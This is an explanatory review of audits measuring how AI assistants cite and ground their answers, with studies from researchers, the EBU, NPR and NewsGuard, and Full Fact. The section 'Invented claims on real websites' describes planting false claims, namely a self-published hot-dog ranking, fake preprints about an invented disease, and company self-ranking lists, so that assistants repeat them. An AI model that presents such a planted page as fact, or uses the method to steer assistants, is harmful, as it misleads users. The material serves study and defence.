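One of the claims was that Ukraine is staging evidence of Russian war crimes. Suppose an assistant answers with five statements, four from the Russian propaganda site News Pravda and one from Reuters. The answer's groundedness would be 100%, but its credible groundedness would be 20%.

Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sources, but when it did, they supported around 60% of the factual statements in the answer. That figure comes from only about two dozen answers. Some of the statements may still have been true, or a better source may also have supported them.

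The audit can't show how often the assistants properly attributed claims from unreliable sources. A sentence such as "Russia's foreign ministry says that Ukraine staged the evidence" is useful, and the ministry's website is the right source for it. But the credibility scores count that citation as non-credible, and the ministry was the most cited non-credible source for both GPT-5 and Qwen Chat. The groundedness scores exclude such sentences because the researchers classed them as "reported claims" and checked only direct assertions.

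The groundedness scores are also imprecise. When part of an answer had no citation, the researchers compared it with every source the answer cited, so it was more likely to be counted as supported if the answer cited more sources. In Qwen Chat's health answers, credible groundedness (80.8%) was higher than overall groundedness (77.3%), which should be impossible if both scores cover the same statements. The judge model assessed each kind of support separately, which may have caused the inconsistency.

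None of these scores measures whether an answer reached the right verdict on the claim. Fact-checkers had also already written about every claim, so the assistants had help they would lack with a new rumour. Depending on the assistant, between 63% and 90% of answers cited at least one fact-checking site.

### Attribution in conversation logs

Vykopal and colleagues wrote their own questions, but Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They found 368,644 cases in which an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message responded to it.

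In 31.9% of these cases, the assistant's answer used attribution phrases such as "research suggests". Only 1.33% of the answers contained an explicit web address.

This ratio probably overstates the gap. The researchers detected attribution by matching phrases, and when one person checked about 20 of the matches, two-thirds were correct. If that rate holds for the rest, about 21% of the answers contained correctly detected attribution, or 16 such answers for every answer with a link. The method must also have missed some attributions, but nobody has measured how many.

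Biswas and Lin also caution that the records may not preserve all the sources that users saw. For example, only 0.5% of Perplexity's recorded answers contained a written web address, yet Vykopal and colleagues found that it cited six sources per answer on average. Some records keep sources in a separate field, but 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had neither a link nor a stored source, though the assistant may still have displayed one on screen.

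The study did not check whether the claims had support, so its figures don't show that 30% of answers made unsupported claims. A link counted even if the linked page had nothing about the claim, and an answer without a link could have been entirely correct. The figures show that an answer that sounds sourced is a poor sign that the record contains a source anyone can open.

The logs also show that in 28.7% of the cases, the user next asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Users did this more often after answers that contained a link, even after adjustment for topic, length and platform. Perhaps people who care about sources ask for links and then question what they get. The logs can't show how many users opened a link or checked an answer elsewhere.

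### Sourcing errors in answers about news

Journalists can judge things that phrase matching can't, such as whether an assistant credited a story to the wrong outlet. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is among the largest audits by journalists. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

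Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant distinguished opinion from fact. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists the main results:

- 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue of any kind.
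- 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attribution.
- 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

A companion toolkit from the EBU divides sourcing errors into finer types, including invented links and unverifiable statements about where information came from. Another type, wrong attribution of syndicated material (produced by one outlet and republished by others), is an error of evidence lineage.

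Gemini raised the averages considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the EBU uses the report to argue that publishers need more control over how assistants use their content. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the journalists' judgements wrong.

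A smaller study from August 2026 checked each link individually. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz relays a Fox News report on the study in *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники* but doesn't name the researchers, so the figures need some caution. The researchers asked the paid versions of four chatbots 100 questions on politically disputed subjects and requested sources each time. The first two columns of the table below show how often each chatbot correctly judged claims designed to expose right-wing and left-wing misconceptions.

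| Chatbot | Right-wing misconceptions | Left-wing misconceptions | Links that worked and supported the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 49% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 32% |

The chatbots gave 419 links, about one per answer, and 104 of them led to pages that did not exist. About 120 more links failed for other reasons. All four chatbots judged claims much better than they cited sources for them. This may be because they answered from memory and found sources afterwards (post-rationalisation), but the answers alone can't confirm it.

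These rates look much worse than the groundedness of 74–86% in the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, partly because that audit counted statements supported by at least one link, while this study counted links that supported an answer. If an answer cites 20 pages and five of them together support everything it says, its groundedness is 100% even if the other 15 support nothing in it.

Assistants did better when tested on whether they would challenge a falsehood. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they tested six chatbots and four search engines. Every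 chatbot rejected the premise of a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They outperformed traditional search results, while the AI summaries above those results did worse. But every question was based on a false story, so the test didn't measure how often the chatbots wrongly reject true ones.

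NPR's result also doesn't contradict the EBU's findings. An answer that correctly blames Russia for the shelling passes NPR's test even if its link is broken, but the EBU's journalists could have marked it down for its sourcing.

### Invented claims on real websites

A researcher who plants a claim on the web knows where it came from and whether it is true. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, describes such a test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place.

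Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking and, by his account, presenting it as unquestionable fact. He says assistants sometimes show a link, but few people click on it. A search engine at least sends users to his page, where they can see that the person ranked first wrote the ranking.

Germain also wrote about invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, the host typed the subject into Google. Its AI summary brought up Germain's website and described two of the officers, one in Portland and one in Miami. The sentences she read out presented their feats as facts, so the answer was well grounded in its source but entirely false.

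Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. The hula-hoop answer shows that they had not solved it by the time of the interview. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot-dog ranking with herself on top, the assistant she tested still named Germain as champion. He suspects his claim had an advantage because a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it. The BBC article said the claim was false, so a correction may have helped spread it.

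Companies can use the same trick to promote their products. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a list that a company had published with itself in first place. The company that calls its water filter the safest on sale could publish such a list.

A second test involved medicine. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg explains how she invented "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. She mentioned it in blogs and in fake preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The lead author's university and the city it was in do not exist. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

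When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids to chatbots, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue light. Smithsonian Magazine names ChatGPT as one of the chatbots. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) adds Gemini and Copilot, in a summary labelled "AI generated".

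Osmanovic Thunström doesn't say whether the chatbots named the preprints as their source. A peer-reviewed paper later cited the condition as real, which she believes made it more credible to the models. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both preprints have since been taken down. Removing a page stops an assistant from finding it there, but has no effect on a model already trained on the text.

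### Failed retrieval and failed reading

An assistant can repeat a false claim for several reasons. Its search may have found only bad pages. It may have found good pages as well, but the model believed the bad one. Or the model may have learned the claim in training and not used the search results at all. Leaving training aside, the share of answers that repeat a false claim is:

share repeating the claim = b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₂

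Here b is the share of searches that return only bad pages. The model repeats the claim at rate r₁ after those searches, and at rate r₂ when it also has a good page. An outside audit measures only the left-hand side.

| Assistant | b | r₁ | r₂ | Answers that repeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |

The two (invented) assistants would get the same result in an audit, but they need different repairs. The first needs a better search program, or a model that warns users when it has only one weak page. The second already finds good pages and needs a model that weighs them better.

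An assistant's citations only partly show what it retrieved, because it may retrieve pages it never cites. Perplexity lists retrieved sources separately, but Vykopal and colleagues left that list out because they wanted only the sources each answer cited. Even a full list would not show which passages of a page the model received. With bixonimania, a chatbot might have received the admission that the paper was made up and ignored it, received only a harmless-looking extract, or relied on training alone.

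The hot-dog test probably had little to do with choosing between sources. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for the subject, so one page can easily dominate. The model may have had nothing to compare with Germain's page, as when o3 was given a single 4chan document in the SMeL Test. Better retrieval would not have found a reliable ranking, because none exists. A good answer would have said that the only source was a journalist's own website.

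In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, asked several assistants for news from Russian state media under EU sanctions. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that some of them found pages that mentioned the sanctions and kept searching, but did not always include the warning in the answer. When the warning was missing in these cases, the failure came after retrieval. Because the testers asked for these outlets by name, the results don't show how often this happens with ordinary questions about the news.

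To separate the causes properly, an auditor would need the retrieved pages in the form the model received them. The auditor could then rerun the model on the same text with one page removed or replaced, as in the controlled experiments. Only the company that runs the assistant has these records in full.

### How quickly results age

Vykopal and colleagues' audit covers both GPT-4o and GPT-5 because OpenAI introduced the newer model while they were collecting answers. Both models are now old, and the researchers say their results describe the second half of 2025. The EBU found some improvement on a BBC study from earlier the same year. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that eight AI search engines were all bad at citing news. Since these audits asked different questions and defined errors differently, their figures don't form a trend.

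Answers can also change from day to day. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for 10 weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were usually correct, but several chatbots changed theirs even though the facts had not changed. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, they gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so an audit on a single day would have recorded only one of these answers.

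Some errors came from outdated information. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Other errors came from calculations that no source contained. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August (14,526) and subtracted the arrivals in July (2,316). The result, 12,210, wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Both starting figures were real, so a user who checked them against official statistics could easily have missed the mistake.

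Audit questions go out of date, as the products do. Once fact-checkers have written about a false claim, an assistant can find their article and repeat its verdict. Vykopal and colleagues reworded their claims to make this harder, but every assistant still retrieved a few of the articles the claims came from. NPR and NewsGuard used recent stories, but these will also become easier as more fact-checks appear. Auditors who want to measure how assistants handle new claims therefore have to keep writing new questions, which makes it harder to compare results from year to year.
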